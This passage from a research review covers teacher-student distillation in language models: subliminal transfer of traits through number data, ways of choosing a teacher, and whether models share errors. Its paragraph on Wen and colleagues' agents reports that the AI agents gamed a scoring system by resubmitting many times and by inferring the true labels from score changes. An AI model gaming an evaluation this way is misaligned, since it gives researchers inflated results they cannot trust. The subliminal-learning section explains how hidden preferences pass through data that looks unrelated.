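Some of these success rates are low, but they are far above chance. Transfer was by far strongest when the two models were identical. Sharing only the starting weights helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo, so the original explanation accounts for only part of the effect. Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs.

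To test what in the numbers carries the preference, they also replaced every number with a random draw that kept only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer survived, but in OLMo only 5 to 36 percent did. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had suggested that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it generates the data. That would explain why the two models need the same starting weights and why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. The Pythia result shows that the frequencies alone can sometimes carry much of the preference.

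Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights, so it doesn't depend on LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model through a small set of added weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, as well as the teacher's own trait.

Transfer between two models was sometimes much stronger in one direction than in the other, and some checkpoints from partway through pretraining were good teachers but poor students. Resemblance alone can't explain this difference, because a symmetric measure of similarity gives the same value whichever model is the teacher.

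On-policy distillation can pass on such preferences too. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text, removed any text that mentioned the animal, and trained the students on the teacher's probabilities. The preference transferred with less training than it needed with numbers, partly because the teacher gives some probability to the animal's name even where the name doesn't appear in the text. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it when the two models were the same.

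### Absorbing a signal and having something to learn

These results seem to contradict the evidence, including the CAPA correlation, that students benefit from teachers unlike themselves. The findings may be compatible if resemblance in token choices or weights affects whether the student can learn from the teacher's signal, while differences in which questions the models answer correctly affect whether that signal contains anything worth learning. No experiment has yet varied these two factors independently, so this remains an interpretation.

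Most tokens in a solution are routine, so a teacher and student can agree on nearly all of them and still reach different answers because of a few decisive steps. In Ma's study, the student's future self shared about 95 percent of its probability with the student on the student's reasoning, yet it earned credit on 105 problems, compared with the student's 70.

The type of task may explain why resemblance matters in some experiments and not in others. Goel and colleagues used questions with two options. A student almost always gives both options some probability, and the cross-entropy loss pushes it towards the teacher's label even when it doesn't. The student can therefore learn almost any label, and its improvement depends mainly on whether the teacher's labels contain useful information. In on-policy distillation, the student has to write a long solution and gets little training signal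 about steps it would never have taken, so its improvement also depends on whether it can learn from the signal it gets.

Absorbing more of the teacher's signal helps a student only if the signal is good. In both the reverse test and subliminal learning, students readily absorbed something that didn't help them. Similarly, in the analysis in *Compatibility Matters* (2026), a closer match between the models' features strengthens the teacher's effect on the student, whatever the direction of that effect. This also fits Dong and colleagues' theory, in which a less similar teacher passes on less of its noise.

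The interpretation doesn't explain why the scores of students trained by Ma's stronger teachers fell by half. If the students had simply failed to absorb the signal, their scores should have stayed about the same. Their reasoning also shrank during training, from about 60,000 tokens to about 1,500. Training may have suppressed the student's own way of reasoning without replacing it, as happened with the end tokens in the experiment by Zhang, Liao and colleagues. Ma tested several explanations for the collapse, but none accounted for it.

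A direct test would train the same student with many teachers that vary separately in closeness (the probability they assign to the student's text) and extra ability (how many problems they solve that the student rarely does). If the interpretation is right, extra ability should help most when the teacher is close, and closeness should help little when the teacher has no extra ability. Ma has one suitable teacher, an earlier version of the future self that is closer to the student than the final version but scores only 12.13. Ma doesn't report how well the student trained with this teacher did.

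Researchers could also keep the teachers the same and change the loss. If resemblance matters because reverse KL gives so little weight to tokens the student assigns low probability, a close teacher's advantage should shrink with forward KL. Zhang, Liao and colleagues switched to forward KL wherever the student gave the teacher's preferred tokens too little probability. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points, but they didn't test whether it reduced the advantage of close teachers over distant ones.

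*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) suggests a way to test whether a close teacher helps only because the student can build on its suggestions. It weights each of the teacher's tokens by how much using that token improves the student's chance of finishing correctly. If so, this weighting should remove much of the close teacher's advantage over a distant one.

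## How can one choose a teacher, or the labels worth learning from?

Someone with several candidate teachers could train a student on each one's labels and keep the best student, but every trial takes a full set of labels and a training run. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that take less work and still predict the result. The most obvious one, the teacher's own accuracy, predicted it poorly in most tests from 2025 and 2026.

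### The teacher's accuracy

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five students on each model's solutions. The rank correlation with a student's final score averaged only 0.23 for the teacher's accuracy and 0.01 for the teacher's size. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3 percent itself but produced the second-worst student every time.

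A measure with a low correlation can still lead to a good choice. The most accurate teacher, Qwen-3-30B-Thinking, produced students that scored on average only 2.0 points below the best result achieved with any teacher. Accuracy was less useful for ranking the other ten teachers.

The loss from choosing the most accurate teacher can be larger. For *In Good GRACEs*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of 15 teachers' solutions to school mathematics problems. The correlation between teacher accuracy and student performance was 0.11. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, produced a student that scored 7.7 points below the best student. The researchers call this shortfall regret.

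*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) found a correlation of −0.07 between teacher accuracy and student performance across nine teachers. Each teacher's accuracy was measured on only 100 to 150 test items, so sampling error of 8 to 10 points may partly explain the weak correlation. Explanation length was more informative. The two teachers whose explanations averaged more than 1,200 characters produced students that failed at the task, while the nine that averaged 725 or fewer produced working students.

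### The student's probability for the teacher's text

Another check that takes little compute is to run the student on a sample of the teacher's text and calculate the average surprisal, the negative log of the probability the student gives each token. Low surprisal means the text is close to what the student would write. Surprisal did better than teacher accuracy, with average correlations of 0.49 in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 0.44 in Panigrahi and colleagues'.

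Choosing a teacher whose text is familiar to the student works only up to a point, because the student learns little from very familiar text. Among the teachers compared for the student Qwen-2.5-7B, the one with the lowest surprisal (0.55) led to a score of 47.6 percent. A teacher with a surprisal of 0.65 led to 52.0 percent, and one at 1.36 led to 42.7 percent.

Yang and colleagues therefore looked for text that is improbable but still among the student's leading options. They rank every possible next token by the student's probability, with 1 for the most probable, and divide the teacher's total rank by its total surprisal:

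$$\text{rank–surprisal ratio} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\,100)}{\sum_t \text{surprisal}_t}$$

A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.1 that ranks second has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.001 that ranks sixtieth has a ratio of 8.7. Adding up the ranks and surprisals before dividing prevents nearly certain tokens from dominating the result, since they have almost no surprisal and their individual ratios would be very large.

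The ratio's correlation with student scores averaged 0.86 with rank capped at 100, and 0.70 with a cap of 50. This result needs to be confirmed on new teachers.

The researchers also used the ratio to choose among six teachers, based on 200 solutions from each. The chosen teacher's students averaged 48.8 percent, compared with 49.4 for the best possible choices and 44.4 for the teachers with the lowest surprisal. But they chose Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for all five students, and it was also the most accurate of the six, so choosing by accuracy would have given the same result.

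The evidence for the ratio is stronger when it is used to choose solutions problem by problem. With 33 candidate solutions per problem, training on the solutions it selected raised Qwen-3-14B to 78.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for random choices and 77.4 percent for the best single teacher. The ratio beat every other selection method for all five students.

Simpler rules can also help when choosing among solutions. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses correct solutions that a teacher generated during its own reinforcement learning. Training on the solution to which the teacher assigned the highest probability worked better on average than training on a random one. For the student least similar to the teachers, choosing by the student's probability beat choosing by the teacher's, by 4.7 points with one teacher and 1.1 with the other. This required running the student on every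 solution.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose choosing the teacher whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the student, which doesn't require complete solutions. Teachers usually begin by restating the problem, so this loss may measure something different from surprisal over a whole solution, where the lowest value wasn't best.

### Gradient-based scores

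A training example's gradient describes how the student's weights would change to fit that example better. Large gradients suggest that the teacher's text is far from what the student can already do, and gradients that point in the same direction suggest that the examples are repetitive. Panigrahi and colleagues combine gradient size and direction in a score called GRACE.

They take four responses from the teacher to each of 512 prompts, calculate the student's gradient $h$ for each response and compress it to 512 numbers. They then divide the prompts into ten parts. For each part, they find the main directions $u_j$ of the gradients in the other nine, and the share $\lambda_j$ of those gradients that lies along each direction. The score is the average over all responses of

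$$\sum_j \frac{(h \cdot u_j)^2}{\lambda_j + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower score is better. If 90 percent of the other gradients lie along one direction and 10 percent along another, a gradient of length 1 adds about 1.1 in the common direction and about 10 in the rare one. The score therefore penalises examples that pull the student in directions the rest of the data doesn't support.

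For the 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the results were:

| Measure | Rank correlation with student's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 0.11 | 7.7 points |
| Student's loss on the teacher's text | 0.44 | 5.4 points |
| Diversity of gradients alone | 0.44 | 14.5 points |
| GRACE | 0.86 | 0.3 points |

On harder mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter student, GRACE's regret was 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for choosing the teacher by accuracy. GRACE requires no true labels, but a teacher that repeats itself can get a deceptively good score, because repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients.

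GRACE did less well in Yang and colleagues' tests, where its correlation averaged 0.59 and the teachers it chose were no better than those with the lowest surprisal. Yang and colleagues used teachers that wrote long chains of reasoning, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues had used teachers that wrote short ones. A score that works for one kind of text may therefore need to be tested again on another.

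### Scoring the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores what the student writes, so its feedback can be examined before training. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample many answers to each problem from the student and mark each one right or wrong. They then compare how strongly two teachers prefer the right answers to the wrong ones. Unlike the overlap ratio, this comparison depends on which answers are correct.

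Suppose teacher A gives the student's right answers an average log probability per token of −0.30 and its wrong ones −0.50, while teacher B gives them −0.25 and −0.35. Teacher B is closer to the student on both, but A separates them by 0.20 and B by only 0.10, so the score favours A. Each problem's difference is then multiplied by

$$K\,p\,(1-p)^K$$

where $p$ is the share of the student's answers that are right and $K$ is the number of attempts the trained student will have. For one attempt, the weight is largest for problems the student solves half the time. For 99 attempts, it is largest for problems the student solves 1 percent of the time.

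The score identified the better teacher in 83.6 percent of 177 comparisons. Choosing the more accurate teacher was right in 49.2 percent, about chance. But the comparisons cover only four pairs of teachers, over many benchmarks and values of $K$. Choosing by accuracy was right 91 percent of the time for one pair and 4 percent for another, so its average is a poor guide to how well it would work on a new pair.

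Training can improve a student's results when it gets few attempts at each problem but worsen them when it gets many. In one of Ge and colleagues' experiments, the student's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by 7.8 points with one attempt, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts fell by 16.7 points. Such reversals were common in mathematics and absent in programming and factual questions.

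### Pilots and the three-teacher study

A small training run measures the student's improvement directly. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small language models, describes such trials. A smaller teacher consistently produced better students than a larger, more capable one during pretraining, but students benefited from the more capable teacher in later training. The small run should therefore use the same stage of training as the full run.

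*Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026) tested teachers for a document-search model, using only English. The teacher with the lowest score produced the best student, but that student was only slightly better than the next best, and each teacher trained only one student.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, July 2026) shows how much a pilot's result can depend on the task and the baseline. The study used three teachers to train separate copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to turn a news article into a summary and five labels, such as its tone and urgency. Two teachers were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, only one of which had been trained to reason, using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The third was a commercial service that used a 120-billion-parameter model and added synthetic examples. All the students started from the same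 401 articles, and those with Llama teachers trained only on final outputs, not on reasoning.

Three language models judged summaries of 93 new articles against a checklist. The same panel's majority votes served as the correct labels.

| Student's training | Teacher's own summaries | Student's summaries | Gain on summaries (95% interval) | Student's label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.3% | – | 47.9% |
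| None, with 2–3 examples in the prompt | – | 70.2% | +13.9 | 58.5% |
| Reasoning teacher | 88.6% | 75.1% | +18.7 (13.1 to 24.4) | 55.3% |
| Non-reasoning teacher of the same size | 68.8% | 56.9% | +0.6 (−5.2 to 6.4) | 57.8% |
| Commercial service | – | 71.0% | +14.7 | 66.3% |

Because the two Llama teachers were the same size, Chaganti concludes that the gain on summaries came from the teacher's reasoning training. But there was only one teacher of each kind, so other differences between them could also be responsible. The reasoning teacher wrote much better summaries itself, so its score on this task would have predicted the result. Putting examples in the prompt gave most of the benefit without any training.

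The best teacher for summaries wasn't the best for labels. On the 22 short articles in the test set, 74 percent of the summaries by students of the non-reasoning teacher were faithful to the article, compared with 55 percent for students of the reasoning teacher. Twenty-two articles are too few for a firm conclusion, and no human checked the judgements of faithfulness. Results also varied greatly between training runs. Three students of the reasoning teacher, trained identically except for the random seed, labelled tone correctly 12 to 58 percent of the time.

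### Learning which labels to trust

A teacher that makes many mistakes can still be useful if there is a way to tell which of its labels are right. *Trust Functions* trains a small neural network to do this:

1. The teacher answers questions whose true answers are known, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the researchers record the activations in the teacher's last layer at the final token it wrote. This token follows the question and any reasoning, so its activations can reflect both.
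3. The small network learns to predict from these activations whether the answer is right.
4. The teacher labels new questions without known answers, and the network estimates the probability that each label is correct.
5. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

The table shows the student's gain as a share of the gain from the same number of true labels. Each range covers several students:

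| Task | Random choice of teacher's labels | Teacher's most confident labels | Labels chosen by the trust function |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 12–91% | 18–94% | 93–114% |
| Competition mathematics | 73–85% | 79–88% | 89–93% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen models | 71–96% | 77–102% | 98–111% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo models | 70–92% | 75–98% | 76–99% |

Some students did better with the teacher's labels than with true labels, partly because of which questions the filter kept. In chess, the filter favoured easier puzzles. The largest student scored 44.1 percent when trained on the teacher's moves for those puzzles, and about the same, 43.6 percent, when trained on the official solutions to them. It scored 39.9 percent when trained on the official solutions to an ordinary selection of puzzles.

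The method reduces the need for true labels on the new task, but it needs many on a related one. For general knowledge, the filter learned from about 100,000 labelled questions in another test. In chess, the researchers measured the effect of having fewer true labels, using the probability that the filter scores a random correct label above a random wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| True labels used to train the filter | Chance of ranking a correct label higher |
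|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

The filter also has to learn from the same kind of task. One trained on chess reached only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

When few true labels are available, the teacher's confidence may be the better filter. When the researchers put five solved examples in the teacher's prompt and kept its most confident answers, Qwen students achieved 86 to 99 percent of the gain from true labels on general knowledge, and OLMo students achieved 55 to 106 percent. This rule uses only the teacher's confidence, whereas Roth and colleagues split the data by comparing the teacher's confidence with the student's.

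A small set of true labels can also help to decide how many of the teacher's labels to keep. If a share $\hat r$ of the $n$ checked labels above some cut-off is wrong, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that cut-off is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This bound is conservative. It requires 150 checked labels with no errors to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent of the labels are wrong, while an exact calculation requires only 29. Both figures assume that the cut-off was fixed before anyone looked at the results.

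### Correcting weak labels

A method can keep doubtful labels and weigh them against the student's predictions. Wen and colleagues' AI agents found one that estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then combines the teacher's label with the untrained student's prediction. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher answers "no". If the teacher is right 70 percent of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63, so the corrected label still favours "yes". If the teacher is right 95 percent of the time, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.17. This method brought no clear improvement with Claude Sonnet 4.

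Another of the agents' methods kept the half of the labels that best fitted the student's internal representation of the examples, for instance because similar examples had the same label, and reached 0.75. A simpler method trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was more confident about, then on all the data, and reached 0.68. All three methods were well above the researchers' own score of 0.23.

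These scores are probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers then tried two methods on new datasets. Both worked in mathematics, but only one worked in programming.

### A worked choice between two teachers

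Suppose a developer has a student model, two candidate teachers, 200 four-option questions with true answers, and thousands more without them. The unlabelled questions alone wouldn't be enough to choose a teacher, as Li and Cai's two worlds show.

The developer starts by finding a good prompt for the student, to get a fair baseline. All three models then answer the 200 questions. The student gets 120 right, teacher A 150 and teacher B 140:

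| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 105 | 88 |
| Only the teacher right (positive flips) | 45 | 52 |
| Only the student right | 15 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 35 | 28 |
| Positive flips, 95% interval | 17 to 29% | 20 to 32% |
| Teacher's lead over the student, 95% interval | 8 to 22 points | 1 to 19 points |

A teacher that guessed would correctly answer about 20 of the 80 questions the student got wrong, or 10 percent of all questions, so both teachers do better than guessing. Teacher B has more positive flips, but copying it would also put more of the student's correct answers at risk. The intervals overlap too much to choose between the teachers.

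Next, the developer checks a sample of each teacher's labels for obvious problems, such as very long explanations or text to which the student assigns almost no probability. The developer can also check what filtering by confidence would remove. If 90 of teacher A's 100 most confident answers are right, keeping only that half would cut the error rate from 25 to 10 percent. But if that half contains only 12 of the 45 positive flips, the filter would remove most of what the teacher could add.

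For the pilot, each teacher labels the same 2,000 new questions, and the developer trains three copies of the student, with different random seeds, on each teacher's labels. As a control, the developer trains other copies on the student's own labels for those questions. The developer uses the 200 true labels only for testing.

The student also has to be compared with one that trains on the true labels alone, which can't be tested on questions it has already seen. The developer therefore splits the 200 questions into five groups of 40, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test once. Each run uses only 160 labels, so the result slightly understates what all 200 would achieve. The average scores might be:

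| Student's training | Score on the 200 questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Its own labels | 62.5% |
| True labels alone | 66.0% |
| Teacher B's labels | 69.5% |
| Teacher A's labels | 71.0% |

Teacher A's student gained 11 points, but it is only 5 points ahead of the student that used no teacher. If one student is right and the other wrong on 42 of the 200 questions, the 95 percent interval for the 5-point lead runs from about −1 to 11. The developer would need about 650 test questions for an 80 percent chance of confirming a lead of that size.

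Confirming the 1.5-point difference between the two teachers would take more than 5,000 questions, so the cheaper teacher is a reasonable choice. Before the full run, the developer should also try adding the true labels to that teacher's labels, using the same five-way split to keep the test questions out of training.

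## Are language models becoming too alike to learn from one another?

If capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, they can learn less from one another. In 2025, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. However, flaws in the tests and the models' common ancestry could produce part of this trend, and the finding doesn't show that gains from training on another model's labels have shrunk.

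### The trend in 130 models

Goel and colleagues took 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and used their published answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) and Big-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. This average rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, and within individual subjects and tasks.

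The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar instruction data. Falcon3's transformer (the standard design for language models) had a CAPA of 0.02 to 0.04 with similar-sized base models from two other developers, compared with 0.16 and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Changing the design did not reliably make models less alike. Among base models, the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to a Falcon3 model that uses a different design, Mamba, than to the other developers' transformers.

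Kim and colleagues, who measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, found a similar trend. Every pair of the 349 models on one leaderboard matched more often than random choice among the wrong options would predict, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on another leaderboard, HELM. They then estimated how much each shared trait contributed:

| Compared with an average pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
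|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row is the sum of three of their estimates. Accuracy therefore still mattered after they accounted for the company and, where they knew it, the architecture.

### Why independent models can look alike

Wrong answer keys can create this trend without any real similarity between the models. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the key is wrong for 20 of them. Suppose also that two models answer independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. When both know the true answer to a question with a wrong key, both give it, and the test counts this as a shared mistake.

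| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each | 60% | 90% |
| Score on the test | 59% | 88% |
| Same answer when the test marks both wrong | 35% | 68% |
| CAPA (hard labels) | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The stronger models rarely make real mistakes on the same question, so the 20 faulty questions account for about two-thirds of the cases where both are marked wrong.

Plausible wrong options have a similar effect. A weak model might guess among all three wrong options, while a strong one rules out two and picks the third. Two strong models would then give the same answer whenever both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong options that are closer to correct, and that their measure doesn't account for this or for differences in difficulty.

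Models that prefer the same answer position would also share some errors for that reason alone. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options on graduate-level science questions and found that part of the models' apparent confidence came from the order.

CAPA also rises when models become more certain, even if their answers stay the same. This can't fully explain the trend in CAPA, because Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures.

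Models from different companies can also have a common origin that outsiders don't know about. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Comparing only models from different developers would not exclude such a pair. Shared ancestry or data makes models alike, which matters to anyone choosing a teacher, but it is a separate cause from capability.

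### Which studies rule out these explanations?

| Study | Ancestry | Question difficulty | Tempting options | Wrong answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Excludes pairs from the same developer | Separate check | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Kim and colleagues | Allows for company and, on one leaderboard, architecture | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
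| Jo and colleagues | Examined afterwards | Controlled | Controlled | Largely absorbed into difficulty |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Compares model families | Allows only for the size of the answer | No options | Checked |

To check the effect of difficulty, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same in every group and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so the check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with capability when questions are equally hard.

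Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as difficult rather than as evidence that the models are alike. This removed much of the apparent correlation between models. The correlation stayed high when they used the same method with all options equally difficult, so the reduction came from accounting for differences in difficulty.

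Some similarity between models remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When Jo and colleagues allowed models to differ in two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters, which tended to match their contributors and families rather than their overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. On HELM, almost all the differences between models were in overall ability, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all had the same blind spots.

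Questions with numerical answers have no tempting wrong options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 models estimate 529 quantities that are hard to know exactly. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this pattern, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. An audit found that the answer key was possibly wrong on 5.5 percent of questions, and removing those questions made little difference.

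This is good evidence that models share errors for reasons other than multiple-choice options and faulty answer keys. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be similar training text or something about the questions. Neither this study nor the one by Jo and colleagues settles whether errors become more similar as models improve. The 15 models had at most 72 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion.

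Ding has limited evidence from newer models. Two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict, but the largest Claude model tested did not. This doesn't fit the idea that shared errors simply increase with capability, though the comparison was exploratory.

### Does choosing another model family help?

A developer might try to avoid shared errors by choosing a teacher from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters from five families.

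By the formula for joint errors, if two models each accept 21 percent of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 10.4 percent of false statements. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this overlap to 8.7 percent. Reducing each model's error rate to 18 percent instead lowers it to 8.6 percent.

The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. With one type of probe (a simple classifier of a model's internal activations), mixing families lowered the correlation by the same amount but reduced joint acceptance of false statements by only 0.9 percentage points. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

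Two families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, joint acceptance still fell by 0.9 points with the first type of probe and stayed at 8.4 percent with the second. Models of similar size showed no clear benefit with either type of probe. Joint acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so testing a particular pair is better than relying on family names.

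Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of this correlation. On a set of carefully written statements with almost no labelling errors, the first type of probe still had an average error correlation of 0.36.

### How shared errors limit a group of teachers

If every available teacher gets a training question wrong, none can supply a correct label for it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 mathematics problems that none of the 67 models solved, or 5.2 percent (95 percent interval, 3.0 to 8.1 percent). Any system that picks one of the models' answers can therefore score at most 94.8 percent on these problems.

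This limit can't be determined from the similarity between pairs of models. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. In one case, either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, and all three fail on 25 percent of questions. In another, either none or exactly two are wrong on every question, so all three never fail together. CAPA or error consistency for each pair could be the same in both cases. Chen found that a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted a joint failure rate of 2.1 percent on the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate.

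Other models can still correct many of a strong model's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best of 15 models got 29 of 305 multiple-choice questions wrong, but at least one other model got 24 of those right. All 15 models missed the other five, some of which may have been unfair, since one concerned a document the models hadn't seen and another was ambiguous.

Recognising which model is right is the harder problem. Chen tested four programs that chose which of 15 models should answer each question. Perfect choices would have scored 4.4 points above the best single model, but the programs achieved at most 9 percent of that improvement. A majority vote among the 15 models scored 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone.

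For the same reason, training only on labels that several teachers agree on is risky. Gorbett and colleagues found that, on three datasets, typically 8 to 37 percent of the statements that two models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes". Agreement among one teacher's repeated answers can also mislead. Ding found that when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a graduate-level science question, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

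Shared errors also don't average out. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 estimates from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7 percent. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with the same number of answers from one model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. Labels from more teachers would add little if the teachers all made the same systematic mistakes.

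Chen's limit applies to choosing among existing answers. It does not apply to a trained student, which can learn a method from questions its teachers answer correctly and use it on questions they all get wrong. The student may also already have the knowledge it needs. Shared errors therefore limit which mistakes the teachers can correct directly, but not how well the student can do.

### Have the gains from training shrunk?

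Goel and colleagues say only that the trend toward more similar models could reduce how much models can learn from one another. Their weak-to-strong correlation is mostly across different tasks, so we can't use it to predict what happens as models improve on the same task.

The following invented pairs show why a smaller gain wouldn't prove that similarity was the cause:

| Pair | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Error consistency | Positive flips | Share of student's errors the teacher gets right |
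|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 70% | 60% | 0.2 | 23.4% | 58% |
| Newer models, equally alike | 90% | 85% | 0.2 | 11.3% | 75% |
| Newer models, more alike | 90% | 85% | 0.4 | 9.1% | 61% |

Positive flips fall by 14.3 points from the first row to the last, but greater similarity accounts for only 2.2 of those points. The rest comes from higher accuracy, which leaves the student with fewer mistakes to correct. On a harder test, both models would score lower and positive flips could rise again.

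Experiments from 2026 show that student models can still learn from other models. Ma's student nearly doubled its programming score by learning from an improved version of itself, and the student in *SWE-growth* improved by learning from a teacher that was slightly weaker overall. These experiments can't show whether such gains are growing or shrinking, because they used different tasks and training methods and didn't compare successive generations of models.

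A direct test would repeat the same training experiment with student-teacher pairs from several generations of models. Researchers would choose questions so that the student's starting accuracy and the teacher's lead are the same in every generation. They would also measure the student's gain from training on labels produced by a retrained copy of itself. If growing similarity is reducing what models can learn from one another, the extra gain from using the teacher's labels instead of the copy's should shrink with each generation.
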